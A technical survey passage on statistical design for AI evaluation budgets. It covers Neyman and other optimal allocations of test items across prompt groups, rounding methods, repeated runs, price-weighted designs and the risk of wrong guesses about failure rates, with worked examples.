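The simplest linear model divides the pool into groups and gives each group its own failure rate. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) describes the typical setting, in which the evaluator knows each input's subject, user group or confidence bin in advance but has to pay for a label or human rating to learn whether the model failed.

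Let group h have target weight W_h, failure rate p_h and share ξ_h of the budget. The feature vector of an item has a 1 in the position of its group and 0 elsewhere, so θ is the list of group failure rates and c is the list of group weights. A mark on a randomly drawn item from group h has variance σ_h² = p_h(1 − p_h), even if some items in the group are harder than others. The information matrix is diagonal, with entries ξ_h/σ_h², and the variance of the estimated overall rate is

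(1/n) Σ W_h²σ_h²/ξ_h.

Because the shares add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ W_hσ_h)² ≤ (Σ W_h²σ_h²/ξ_h)(Σ ξ_h) = Σ W_h²σ_h²/ξ_h.

The two sides are equal only if each ξ_h is proportional to W_hσ_h. The c-optimal shares are therefore

ξ_h = W_hσ_h / Σ W_gσ_g,

where the sum runs over all groups g, and the smallest possible variance is (Σ W_hσ_h)²/n. Elfving's construction leads to the same answer, since only one set of multipliers satisfies its constraint here, namely u_h = W_hσ_h.

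Survey statisticians knew this rule long before Elfving's theorem. It is named after Neyman for his *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), although *Another Solution for Some Optimum Allocation Problem* (2022) also credits work that Tschuprow published in 1923. The rule does not depend on a model of how difficulty affects failure. The evaluator fixes the number of items for each group in advance, draws them at random within the group, and takes the weighted average of the group failure rates. This design-based estimate is unbiased however the items are divided among the groups, provided that every group gets at least one item and the weights match the pool. Calculating the true σ_h would require results for every item in the pool, so *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* uses the exact rule only as a benchmark for practical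 methods.

The same algebra shows how the other criteria divide the budget. If the evaluator weights the variance of group h's rate by ℓ_h, the best share for that group is proportional to √ℓ_h × σ_h. Ordinary A-optimality sets every ℓ_h to 1, I-optimality sets it to W_h, and Neyman allocation sets it to W_h². A-optimality therefore gives the Neyman allocation when its weights are the squares of the target weights. The evaluator could also define the coefficients as W_hp_h, each group's contribution to the overall rate, and use unweighted A-optimality.

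Morikawa and colleagues show that sampling without replacement from a finite pool lowers the variance by an amount that does not depend on the allocation, so the best shares do not change unless a group runs out of items. If an item in group h costs k_h, the best number of items from that group is proportional to W_hσ_h/√k_h. A group whose items cost four times as much as the others should therefore get half as many items, relative to the other groups, as it would at equal prices.

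### An example with three groups

Suppose 80% of the prompts that an assistant receives are routine, 15% are difficult and 5% are adversarial, meaning that users wrote them to provoke a failure. The assistant fails on 0.5% of routine prompts, 5% of difficult ones and 30% of adversarial ones. The overall failure rate is

0.80 × 0.005 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0265, or 2.65%.

The evaluator has a budget of 400 items. A simple random sample has a standard error of √(0.0265 × 0.9735/400), or 0.80 percentage points. Proportional allocation fixes the numbers at 320 routine, 60 difficult and 20 adversarial items, so the mix no longer varies by chance. Its variance is Σ W_hσ_h²/n = 0.0216/400, which gives a standard error of 0.73 points.

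For Neyman allocation, the standard deviations of the marks are 0.0705 for routine items, 0.2179 for difficult items and 0.4583 for adversarial items. Multiplying them by the target weights gives 0.0564, 0.0327 and 0.0229, which add up to 0.1120. Dividing 400 items in these proportions gives 201 routine, 117 difficult and 82 adversarial items. The standard error is 0.1120/√400, or 0.56 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 820 items to match this standard error.

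Unweighted A-optimality allocates items in proportion to σ_h alone, which gives 38 routine, 117 difficult and 245 adversarial items. The standard error of the overall rate rises to 0.98 percentage points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 270 items. This is worse than choosing all 400 items at random, because A-optimality gives equal weight to errors in the routine and adversarial rates, while the routine rate has 16 times the adversarial rate's weight in the overall average. The 38 routine items account for 88% of the variance. They include no failures about five times in six, but a single failure among them adds 2.1 percentage points to the estimated overall rate, compared with 0.4 points under Neyman allocation.

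The table compares these designs with those from the other criteria. Standard errors are in percentage points, and the groups appear in the order routine, difficult, adversarial.

| Design | Items in each group | Standard error of overall rate | Standard errors of group rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 320, 60, 20 | 0.80 | 0.4, 2.8, 10.5 |
| Proportional | 320, 60, 20 | 0.73 | 0.4, 2.8, 10.2 |
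| Neyman (c-optimal) | 201, 117, 82 | 0.56 | 0.5, 2.0, 5.1 |
| D-optimal | 134, 133, 133 | 0.60 | 0.6, 1.9, 4.0 |
| I-optimal | 101, 135, 164 | 0.65 | 0.7, 1.9, 3.6 |
| A-optimal, unweighted | 38, 117, 245 | 0.98 | 1.1, 2.0, 2.9 |
| G-optimal | 8, 72, 320 | 2.04 | 2.5, 2.6, 2.6 |

The D-optimal design splits the budget equally among the groups regardless of their failure rates. It comes close to Neyman allocation here only because the largest group also has the least variable marks. The G-optimal design estimates all three group rates with about the same precision, but it assigns only eight items to the prompts that make up most of the use.

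The variance under Neyman allocation is lower than under proportional allocation by 1/n times the weighted variance of the σ_h, so the improvement is larger when σ_h differs more between groups. If the three failure rates were 30%, 50% and 70%, the standard deviations would all lie between 0.46 and 0.50, and proportional allocation would be 99.9% efficient. The improvement in the example is large because one group has very few failures and another has many.

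Rare failures still make the usual confidence interval unreliable. With 201 routine items and a failure rate of 0.5%, the evaluator has a 37% chance of seeing no routine failures, in which case the interval for the overall rate is too narrow.

### Checking proportional allocation

An evaluator who starts with proportional allocation can use the optimality inequality to find out where it wastes budget. Dette and Holland-Letz (2009), in *A geometric characterization of c-optimal designs for heteroscedastic regression*, proved a version for noise that varies between items and depends on the unknown coefficients, as it does for pass/fail marks. When M has an inverse, the condition for these marks is

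(f(x)′M⁻¹c)² ≤ c′M⁻¹c for every x in the pool.

For an item in group h, the left side is (W_hσ_h/ξ_h)², which equals σ_h² under proportional allocation because ξ_h = W_h. This is 0.0050 for routine items, 0.0475 for difficult items and 0.21 for adversarial items. The right side is 0.0216. The inequality fails for difficult items and for adversarial items, where the left side is nearly ten times the right, so both groups should get more of the budget and routine items less.

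Morikawa and colleagues show that adding an item to a group of n_h items lowers the variance by exactly W_h²σ_h²/(n_h(n_h + 1)). Adding a 21st adversarial item lowers the variance about 40 times as much as dropping one of 320 routine items raises it. Each further exchange of this kind lowers the variance by less, and at the Neyman shares the left and right sides both equal 0.0126 for all three groups.

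The guaranteed efficiency of proportional allocation is only 0.0216/0.21, or 10%. Its true efficiency is 0.0126/0.0216, or 58%, so Neyman allocation would need 232 items to match proportional allocation with 400.

### When the estimator changes the best allocation

The best shares also depend on how the evaluator calculates the estimate. An evaluator may have a surrogate's predicted mark for every item in the pool and use the tests only to correct the average prediction. The error then comes from the residuals, the differences between real and predicted marks, so σ_h should be the standard deviation of the residuals in group h. A group of difficult prompts needs few tests if the surrogate predicts well which ones the model will fail.

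*Optimal sampling for design-based estimators of regression models* (Chen and Lumley, 2021) derived this rule for medical research, where error-prone records exist for every patient and accurate measurements for only some. The target was a regression coefficient, so the paper applied Neyman's formula to each patient's influence on that coefficient. In one set of simulations, which selected 600 people out of 4,000, the allocation designed for a simple weighted estimator reduced that estimator's mean squared error by 18% compared with simple random sampling. With an estimator that also used nearly perfect auxiliary data, the error fell by more than three quarters under every design, but the same allocation did about 14% worse than simple random sampling.

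### When unweighted A-optimality is the right choice

Suppose the groups are hazard categories, such as weapons, self-harm and fraud, and the evaluator will publish a failure rate for each one. The precision required for each rate then doesn't depend on how often users ask about that hazard. Unweighted A-optimality minimises the sum of the squared standard errors of the published rates, which suits an evaluator who considers an error of a given size equally serious in every category. With the failure rates in the example, this sum is less than half as large under the A-optimal design as under Neyman allocation. If some categories matter more, Yang and colleagues recommend weighted A-optimality.

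The coefficients must also be the failure rates themselves. Many statistical packages instead fit log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), whose estimates are least precise when failures are rare. A-optimality for the three log-odds therefore reverses the order of the shares, giving 68% of the budget to routine items and 10% to adversarial ones.

Leaderboards are another case where each estimate matters separately. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. It uses A-optimality because every model's score needs its own narrow confidence interval. Its rule is more likely to request a human judgement when people tend to disagree, when the comparison has a large effect on the scores, and when the judgement is cheap. In a test on synthetic data with three ways of scoring, the average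 error was 4% to 15% lower than with random selection. The 95% intervals for the two methods overlapped in all three cases, so this is only weak evidence of an improvement.

Unweighted A-optimality and Neyman allocation give the same design when all groups have equal target weights, as in a plain average of several parameters. Sagnol lists this average among the standard targets of c-optimality. The designs differ only when the groups have different weights, as they usually do in real use.

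An evaluator who wants both an overall rate and separate group rates can compromise with a maximin design, described by Yeh and Zhou, which makes the lowest of several efficiencies as high as possible. In the example, 124 routine, 105 difficult and 171 adversarial items give an efficiency of about 81% both for the overall rate and for the unweighted sum of the group variances. Compared with Neyman allocation, this raises the standard error of the overall rate from 0.56 points to 0.62 and lowers that of the adversarial rate from 5.1 points to 3.5.

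## Turning optimal weights into a list of whole test items

An optimal design gives shares of the budget, such as 58.6% easy and 41.4% hard items, but an evaluator can run only whole tests. With a budget of 10, these shares come to 5.86 easy and 4.14 hard items. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 6 and 4, which add up to 10, but rounded counts don't always add up to the budget. Pukelsheim and Rieder looked at 20 published A-optimal designs for polynomial curves, with shares rounded to three decimal places, as if for 1,000 observations. The rounded shares added up to 1 in only ten of the designs.

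The problem is harder if each item can be used only once. Every count must then be 0 or 1, so no item's share can exceed 1/n, and an item whose optimal count is 0.5 must be either included or left out.

### Apportionment

Pukelsheim and Rieder treat rounding as the problem of dividing seats in a parliament, where each party's share of the vote has to become a whole number of seats. Their method is one that John Quincy Adams proposed for the US Congress. For n tests and a design that gives positive shares to ℓ distinct items, it works as follows:

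1. Multiply each share by n − ℓ/2 and round every result up.
2. If the counts add up to less than n, add a test to the item with the smallest ratio of count to share, and repeat until the total is n.
3. If they add up to more than n, remove a test from the item with the largest value of (count − 1)/share, and repeat.

For the easy and hard items, the multiplier is 10 − 1 = 9. Multiplying the exact shares by 9 gives 5.27 and 3.73, which round up to 6 and 4. The trace for this design is 5.833, compared with 5.828 for the exact shares, so rounding reduces efficiency by about 0.1%.

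Adams's method guarantees an efficiency of at least 1 − ℓ/n under every common criterion, where n is the total number of tests and ℓ is the number of items with positive optimal weight. If each item's rounded share is at least r times its optimal share, the rounded design has at least r times the optimal design's information about every combination of the coefficients, so no variance grows by more than a factor of 1/r. Multiplying each optimal share by n − ℓ and rounding up adds less than one test per item, so the total stays below n. Some allocation of n tests therefore gives every item at least n − ℓ times its optimal share. Adams's method makes the smallest ratio of count to optimal share as large as possible, so that ratio is at least n − ℓ, and dividing it by n shows that r is at least 1 − ℓ/n.

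The true loss is usually much smaller, because small changes in the shares have almost no effect near the optimum. For a D-optimal polynomial design with ten coefficients and 400 tests, the guarantee allows a loss of 2.5%, but Pukelsheim and Rieder's more precise bound for this case is below 0.01%.

The guarantee holds only if there are at least as many tests as items with positive shares. An optimal design for ten features may need up to 55 items, and the guaranteed efficiency with 400 tests is still 86%. For 100 features the limit is 5,050 items, so the guarantee is useless for a budget of a few hundred tests.

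Adams's method also never reduces the number of tests for any item when the budget grows, so an evaluator who finds money for 50 more tests can keep all the earlier results. *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (2025) uses a different way of rounding but notes this property and describes Adams's method as more common. Hamilton's method, which gives leftover tests to the items with the largest fractional parts, can take tests away from an item when the budget grows.

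Rounding can greatly reduce efficiency when there are very few tests. Imhof, López-Fidalgo and Wong (2001), in *Efficiencies of rounded optimal approximate designs for small samples*, found that for some criteria the efficiency of a rounded polynomial design can change by as much as 25% when the sample size changes by one. *Ascent with Quadratic Assistance for the Construction of Exact Experimental Designs* (2018) notes part of the reason, which is that Adams's method cannot add an item that the approximate design leaves out. Suppose an evaluator has five tests and wants to fit a straight line with the smallest possible worst-case prediction variance. Rounding puts three tests at one end and two at the other, which loses 20% of the efficiency, while putting two at each end and one in the middle loses only 11%. *Single and multi-objective optimal designs for group testing experiments* (2025),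 which concerns pooled tests for infectious disease, also found that the exact designs often included extra points when resources were limited. Its single-objective designs all had efficiencies above 96%.

For groups of items with separate failure rates, *Efficient rounding of sampling allocations* (Pukelsheim, 1997) recommends Jefferson's method, which rounds down and so favours larger groups. The paper's example has three groups with ideal counts of 15.3, 11.5 and 3.2 out of 30. Jefferson's method gives either 16, 11 and 3 or 15, 12 and 3, both with variances within about 0.2% of the ideal. Adams's method, which rounds up, gives 15, 11 and 4, with a variance 0.6% above the ideal. Pukelsheim concedes that such differences have no practical importance. A more serious risk is that Jefferson's method can give a very small group no items, which would bias the estimate of the overall rate.

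### Items that can be used only once

If many items share the same features, the limit of one use per item matters only when a group runs out. Suppose the budget is 400 items and the pool has plenty of easy and medium items but only 100 hard ones. The A-optimal design would use 166 hard items. Using all 100 and filling the other 300 places with easy items gives a trace (the sum of the variances) of 6.67, which is 14% higher than it would be without the shortage. This is the best design the pool allows. Hard items have the largest gain, 16, but none are left, and replacing easy items, with a gain of 3.6, with medium ones, with a gain of 2.2, would not help.

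Choosing whole items is harder when every item in the pool has its own feature vector. The evaluator can still solve the approximate problem by letting each count take any value between 0 and 1, but some counts will be fractions. Fixing the information matrix and the total imposes k(k + 1)/2 + 1 linear conditions on the counts, where k is the number of features, and some optimal solution has no more fractional counts than conditions. With two features, at most four items have fractional counts, few enough to try every combination of including or excluding them. With a 100-dimensional embedding, a list of 100 numbers that a language model computes from the text of a prompt, all the items in a pool of 1,000 may have fractional counts.

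### Greedy exchange

Fedorov's exchange method works directly with whole items. The evaluator starts with any n items, swaps a chosen item for an unused one whenever that improves the criterion, and stops when no swap helps. If the evaluator starts with five easy and five hard items, replacing a hard item with an easy one lowers the sum of the variances from 0.600 to 0.583. Every further swap raises it, so the search ends at six easy and four hard items.

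Lau and Zhou (2020), in *A Local Search Framework for Experimental Design*, analysed this method for items that can be used at most once. For D-optimality, measured by the kth root of the determinant, a final list of n items with k features achieves at least (n − k − 1)/n of the best possible value. With 400 items, that is about 97% for ten features and 75% for 100 features.

A-optimality has no such general guarantee, and the search can stop at a list that is arbitrarily worse than the best one. Lau and Zhou show that a large enough budget prevents this if some nearly optimal design spreads its information fairly evenly. They measure evenness by the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue of the information matrix divided by the smallest. Coming within a factor of 1 + ε of the best variance requires a budget on the order of (1 + √κ)k/ε. Nearly duplicate features make κ large, so the evaluator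 should remove them before searching.

A simpler greedy method adds items one at a time and never removes any. *Optimal Design for Adaptive In-Context Prompt Tuning in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) uses it to choose which examples people should label to include in a prompt, with each example labelled at most once. At each step, the method picks the example that most reduces the largest prediction variance over a set of test questions. Under the linear model this choice doesn't depend on the labels, so the method can choose the whole list before anyone labels an example.

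### Rounding by regret minimisation

Allen-Zhu and colleagues use the approximate solution to guide the swaps. They first transform the feature vectors so that the approximate design's information matrix becomes the identity, so it has equal information in every direction. They then look for n whole items whose information matrix has a smallest eigenvalue close to 1. Such a list has almost as much information as the approximate design in every direction, so it is nearly optimal under the A-, D-, G- and other common criteria.

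The algorithm begins with an arbitrary list. At each step it weights directions, giving more weight to those the current list covers poorly. It then replaces the item that contributes least under this weighting with the unused item that contributes most. It stops when the smallest eigenvalue is large enough. The name comes from the theory of repeated games, where regret is a player's loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. The proof uses a bound on this regret to show that the swaps must succeed.

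For n ≥ 5k/ε² and ε ≤ 1/3, the resulting variance is at most 1 + 8ε times the best. These constants are too large to help with a small test. For ten features, the theorem requires at least 450 items, and at that size it guarantees only that the variance is within 3.7 times the best. Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to improve the constants, and in their experiments the algorithm worked with budgets as small as 1.2 times the number of features.

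Chen and Biros (2025), in *Extensions of the Regret-Minimization Algorithm for Optimal Design*, changed the formula for weighting the directions. One of their bounds requires n ≥ Ck log k/ε to guarantee a variance within a factor of 1 + ε of the best. C depends on the selected items, so it is known only after the selection, but it was usually between 2.5 and 3.5 in 38 experiments. For ten features and a 10% margin, those values give roughly 600 to 800 items, while the older bound, as they state it, requires 32,000. The proof allows repeated items. Their experiments chose images for training classifiers, so they don't provide direct evidence about estimating failure rates.

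The table compares the guarantees for a design with k features. The last row covers Lau and Zhou's randomised exchange, which uses the approximate solution to set the probabilities of items entering and leaving the list.

| Method | Budget needed | Guarantee | Each item used only once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams's apportionment | n ≥ ℓ | Efficiency at least 1 − ℓ/n, any common criterion | No |
| Exchange, D-optimality | n > k + 1 | At least (n − k − 1)/n of the best value | Yes |
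| Exchange, A-optimality | Order of (1 + √κ)k/ε | Variance within 1 + ε | Yes |
| Regret minimisation, 2017 | 5k/ε², with ε ≤ 1/3 | Within 1 + 8ε, any common criterion | Yes |
| Regret minimisation, 2025 | 16k log k/ε², or Ck log k/ε | Within 1 + ε, any common criterion | Not in the proof |
| Randomised exchange | 2k/ε, with ε ≤ 1/200 | Variance within 1 + ε, with high probability for large k | Yes |

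An evaluator can calculate a guaranteed minimum efficiency for the finished list instead of relying on these worst cases. This is the variance of the approximate optimum with the same ceilings, divided by the list's variance. The evaluator can also run several of these methods and keep the best list.

### Fewer items than features

This check can fail when the budget is smaller than the number of features. The information matrix then has no inverse, so the evaluator has to add a positive constant λ to each diagonal entry. This amounts to a prior belief that the coefficients are close to known values, with variance 1/λ when the noise variance is 1. *Strong Formulations and Algorithms for Regularized A-optimal Design* (Li, 2025) studies how far the best list of whole items can be from the approximate optimum when λ is added.

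For a pool of N items and n ≥ k, the ratio of the two is at most (N − k + 1)/(n − k + 1). For 400 items from a pool of 1,000, the bound is about 2.5 with ten features and 3.0 with 100. When n is below k, the ratio can grow without limit as λ approaches zero.

In the simplest case, 50 items are chosen for a 100-dimensional embedding from a pool of 100, each of which measures a different coefficient. A list of 50 leaves the other 50 coefficients at their prior variance of 1/λ. The approximate design can use half of every item, which reduces the variance of all 100 coefficients. With λ = 0.01, the sum of the variances is 5,050 for the best list but only 196 for the approximate design, a ratio of 26. With λ = 0.0001, the ratio is about 2,500. A good score for the approximate design is therefore no evidence that any list of 50 items would do well.

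Li derives a stronger approximate problem that accounts for how few directions n items can cover. For n below k, its optimum is within a factor of (k − 1)/(k − n) of the best list. That factor is 1.98 for 50 items and 100 dimensions. A greedy method that adds items one at a time has the same guarantee. In the example above, the stronger problem gives exactly 5,050. Of that, 5,000 comes from the 50 coefficients that the tests do not measure, and no other choice of 50 items would reduce it. A list that is nearly optimal by this criterion can therefore leave half the coefficients at their prior guesses.

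The overall failure rate is no easier to estimate from such a list. An unbiased linear estimate exists only if the pool's average feature vector is a linear combination of the 50 chosen vectors, and in a 100-dimensional space it usually isn't. An evaluator with 50 items should either reduce the embedding to a few features or ignore it and draw the items at random. At a true failure rate of 10%, a random sample of 50 items gives a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

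### New prompts or repeated runs

Classical theory assumes that another observation at the same point adds new information, but rerunning a prompt adds information only about that prompt, and may add none.

Suppose the evaluator draws n prompts at random from a large pool and runs each one m times. Let pᵢ be the model's failure probability on prompt i, let σ_b² be the variance of pᵢ between prompts, and let σ_w² be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance within a prompt. The average of m independent runs on prompt i has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m. Over the random choice of the prompt, this average therefore has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/m. Averaging over n independent prompts gives

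variance = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm).

If every call to the model costs the same, the budget fixes the total number of calls B = nm. Substituting n = B/m turns the variance into (mσ_b² + σ_w²)/B, which increases with m whenever prompts differ in difficulty. One run per prompt is therefore best, as in Miller's example. At m = 1, the numerator is σ_b² + σ_w² = p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate, so the variance is p(1 − p)/B, the same as for a simple random sample.

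Repeated runs of the same item become useful once the sample includes every item in a finite pool, because the only remaining error then comes from randomness in the model's answers.

Repeated runs are much more valuable for finding which prompts can cause a failure. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran two small models on all 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on risk categories from regulations and company policies. They ran each prompt 5 times, then 150 times in a separate experiment.

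| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Increasing the runs per prompt from 5 to 150 barely changed the average rates, but it doubled the number of prompts known to fail for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma. The averages were stable because the 5-run experiment already covered the whole pool with 28,470 calls. By the formula, the standard error of Qwen's rate on these prompts was at most 0.16 percentage points, and even a single run per prompt would have kept it below 0.35 points. The number of prompts known to fail depends on the chance of seeing at least one failure in m runs, 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ. For a prompt that fails 1% of the time, this chance is 5% with 5 runs and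 78% with 150.

These counts depend heavily on the AI judge, which agreed with one of the researchers on 80% of 200 responses. A single false alarm in 150 runs is enough for a prompt to be listed as failing, but it barely changes the average.

An evaluator who wants to find failing prompts can also choose which prompts to repeat. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the 5-run results and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. Of the top tenth for Qwen, 41% failed in the 150-run experiment, compared with 16% of all the prompts in the ranking. For Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%. Because this method favours risky prompts, the failure rate among the selected prompts greatly overstates the rate for the benchmark.

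### Items with unequal prices

When items differ in price, the budget is a sum of money and the number of tests is free to vary. Let group h have target weight W_h, standard deviation σ_h, price k_h per item and n_h items. The evaluator minimises Σ W_h²σ_h²/n_h subject to Σ k_hn_h = B, where B is now the money available. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ W_hσ_h√k_h)² ≤ (Σ W_h²σ_h²/n_h)(Σ k_hn_h),

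with equality only when n_h is proportional to W_hσ_h/√k_h. This proves the square-root cost rule given earlier alongside Neyman allocation. The money spent on each group is proportional to W_hσ_h√k_h, so a higher price means fewer items from that group but more spending on it.

Expensive items are often the hard ones, so accounting for price reduces the extra tests that Neyman allocation gives them. In the earlier pool of routine and hard items, with failure rates of 1% and 19%, the Neyman shares are about 20% and 80%. If a routine item costs $1 and a hard one $16, the best design has almost equal numbers of each, and $3,400 buys 200 routine and 200 hard items. With the Neyman shares, the same budget would buy 53 routine and 209 hard items, and the variance would be 13% higher. Prices for the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified differ by a factor of up to 400, which changes the best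 number of items by a factor of up to 20.

The rule also applies to designs with general features. If the evaluator divides each item's feature vector by both its noise standard deviation and the square root of its price, the equivalence theorem and Elfving's construction give the best share of the money to spend on each item, rather than the best share of the tests. Lau and Zhou's randomised exchange can turn these shares into whole items under several budgets at once, such as money and staff time. Its guarantee requires each budget to be at least 2k/ε times the most that any single item uses.

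Picking the cheapest items within a group to save money can bias the estimated failure rate, because the model may fail less often on cheap items than on expensive ones. The evaluator can avoid this bias by making each price band a separate group and sampling at random within it.

Repeated runs can also be worthwhile when new prompts are expensive. Suppose each new prompt costs a to write and each run, including marking, costs b. Running n prompts m times each then costs n(a + mb), and the variance for a fixed budget is smallest when m is about √(aσ_w²/(bσ_b²)). If having an expert write a prompt costs 20 times as much as a run, and the variance within prompts (σ_w²) is twice the variance between them (σ_b²), the best plan is about six runs per prompt. Its variance is 45% lower than that of running each prompt once on the same budget. For prompts from an existing benchmark, a is close to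 zero and a single run is again best.

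## Why the best design depends on failure probabilities that are not yet known

Neyman allocation and the square-root cost rule both require the standard deviation of the marks in each group, √(p(1 − p)), which depends on p, the failure rate being estimated. Item response models have the same problem, because which items are most informative depends on the ability being measured.

### Local optimality

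Chernoff (1953), in *Locally Optimal Designs for Estimating Parameters*, studied *locally optimal* designs, which are best at one particular value of the unknown parameters. The experimenter guesses that value, calculates the information matrix as if the guess were true, and chooses the best design for that matrix. Chernoff showed that for large n, the limits on the number of distinct items are the same as in the linear theory.

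The equivalence theorem also applies only at the guessed values. The evaluator calculates the gains from the guessed variances, so a design based on a bad guess can still satisfy the theorem's inequality at every item. According to *Optimal designs for multi-response generalized linear models with applications in thermal spraying* (2013), local designs are well justified when the experimenter already knows something about the parameters, and otherwise serve as benchmarks for designs that need less knowledge.

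### A-optimal designs for logistic models

In a logistic model, the log-odds of failure are a weighted sum of the item's features, φ(x)′θ. One test of item x adds p(1 − p)φ(x)φ(x)′ to the information about θ, where p is the item's failure probability. The factor p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0, so log-odds are hard to estimate when failures are rare.

Yang and colleagues give an exact formula for the A-optimal shares wᵢ when there are as many distinct feature vectors as coefficients. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, let cᵢ be the ith diagonal entry of (XX′)⁻¹, and let νᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The A-optimal shares minimise the trace Σ cᵢ/(wᵢνᵢ), so wᵢ is proportional to √(cᵢ/νᵢ).

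A full factorial design tests every combination of several two-level factors, such as short or long prompts with or without tools. If the statistical model includes every interaction between the factors, all the cᵢ are equal and the A-optimal shares are proportional to 1/√νᵢ, so they are equal only if νᵢ is the same for every combination. This happens when the factors have no effect, or when the AI model fails 10% of the time on some combinations and 90% of the time on the others.

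Suppose the four combinations of two factors have failure rates of 1%, 5%, 5% and 20%. The A-optimal design for estimating the logistic coefficients gives them 46%, 21%, 21% and 12% of the test items, and equal shares are 79% as efficient. The Neyman shares, which are best for estimating the plain average of the four failure rates, are nearly the reverse, at 11%, 23%, 23% and 43%.

Yang and colleagues also tested A-optimality in simulations based on a soldering experiment with 48 circuit boards, where the outcome was a count of defects. The A-optimal design reduced the average error in the coefficients by about 10% compared with the original design. They treated the coefficients fitted to the real data as the truth and also used them to choose the design, so this reduction assumes a perfect guess. They warn that efficiency falls as the guess becomes less accurate.

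### What a wrong guess costs

In the earlier three-group example, routine, difficult and adversarial prompts make up 80%, 15% and 5% of use, with failure rates of 0.5%, 5% and 30%. If the evaluator guesses the difficult and adversarial rates correctly but guesses 0.01% for routine prompts, Neyman allocation gives 50 routine, 206 difficult and 144 adversarial items. The true standard error with this allocation is 0.85 percentage points, compared with 0.80 for a simple random sample of 400 items.

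| Guessed routine rate | Items (routine, difficult, adversarial) | Standard error expected from the guess | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 6, 232, 162 | 0.28 | 2.32 |
| 0.01% | 50, 206, 144 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| 0.05% | 97, 178, 125 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 0.5% (correct) | 201, 117, 82 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 303, 57, 40 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 351, 29, 20 | 2.28 | 0.85 |

A guess that is ten times too high costs about as much as one that is ten times too low. Larger errors are more dangerous on the low side. If s_h is the guessed standard deviation in group h and σ_h the true one, the variance is

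(1/n)(Σ W_hs_h)(Σ W_hσ_h²/s_h).

As any one guess s_h approaches zero, the variance grows without limit. A guess that is too high can increase the variance only by a limited amount, because the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail mark never exceeds ½. A high guess also leads the evaluator to overestimate the design's error, while a low guess makes the evaluator overconfident.

The results may not show that a guessed failure rate was too low. With 50 routine items and a true failure rate of 0.5%, there is a 78% chance that none fail, which looks like confirmation that the rate is close to 0.01%. A single routine failure adds 1.6 percentage points to the estimated overall rate.

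### A minimum share for each group

The evaluator can limit the loss of precision by setting a minimum number of items for each group before applying the Neyman formula. With at least 80 items per group, the guess of 0.01% gives 80 routine, 188 difficult and 132 adversarial items, and the standard error falls from 0.85 to 0.70 points.

A minimum tied to the target weights works better here. Suppose every group must get at least half its proportional share, which is 160 items for routine prompts. The other 240 items are split into 141 difficult and 99 adversarial, and the standard error is 0.57 points, almost as low as with a correct guess. This rule also keeps the variance to at most twice that of proportional allocation, whatever the failure rates are, because if every share ξ_h is at least W_h/2, then Σ W_h²σ_h²/ξ_h is at most 2Σ W_hσ_h². With the correct guess, the minimum would have no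 effect, because all three Neyman shares exceed it.

### A pilot sample

To replace the guess with data, the evaluator can run a pilot that tests a few items from each group, then use the estimated standard deviations to allocate the remaining budget. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, analysed this method for experiments that compare a treatment with a control, where the two arms correspond to the groups. If all the pilot outcomes in one arm are the same, its estimated variance is zero and the Neyman formula gives it no further observations. The worst-case variance is therefore infinite for any finite pilot.

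When failures are rare, a small pilot usually finds none. A pilot with 18 items from each of the three groups has a 91% chance of finding no routine failures. The estimated standard deviation for routine prompts would then be zero, and the formula would assign them no more items, even though they make up 80% of use. If one routine item does fail, the estimate is 0.24, more than three times the true value of 0.07.

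Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, proved that a small pilot can leave Neyman allocation less precise than an equal split even when the main experiment is very large. This happens when the arms have similar variances or when outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that extreme values account for much of the variance. Pass-or-fail marks have high kurtosis when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the kurtosis is 198, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

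Yamin instead calculates a confidence interval for each arm's standard deviation and applies the Neyman formula to the midpoints. An arm with no pilot failures still gets observations, because the upper end of its interval is above zero. In simulations based on four field experiments, with a pilot of 30, the average loss from using the raw pilot estimates was infinite in six of nine settings. The midpoint rule and its extensions to more groups were never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than the design without pilot information. With a pilot of 500 in a stratified experiment, the new rule achieved 47% of the possible improvement, compared with 31% for the raw estimates.

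A pilot also uses up budget. For a total budget of n observations, Yamin recommends a total pilot size of roughly n^(2/3), or about 100 observations out of 1,000 and 54 out of 400. The proof covers two-arm experiments and shows only that a pilot of this size comes within a constant factor of the best possible worst-case performance.

### Priors and worst-case designs

The evaluator can use a prior to give weight to several possible failure rates. To minimise the expected variance of the estimated overall rate, the evaluator averages σ_h² over the prior and gives group h a share proportional to W_h times the square root of that average. Suppose the evaluator thinks failure rates of 0.01% and 0.5% are equally likely for routine items. The average variance is about half the variance at 0.5%, so the design stays fairly close to the one for the higher rate.

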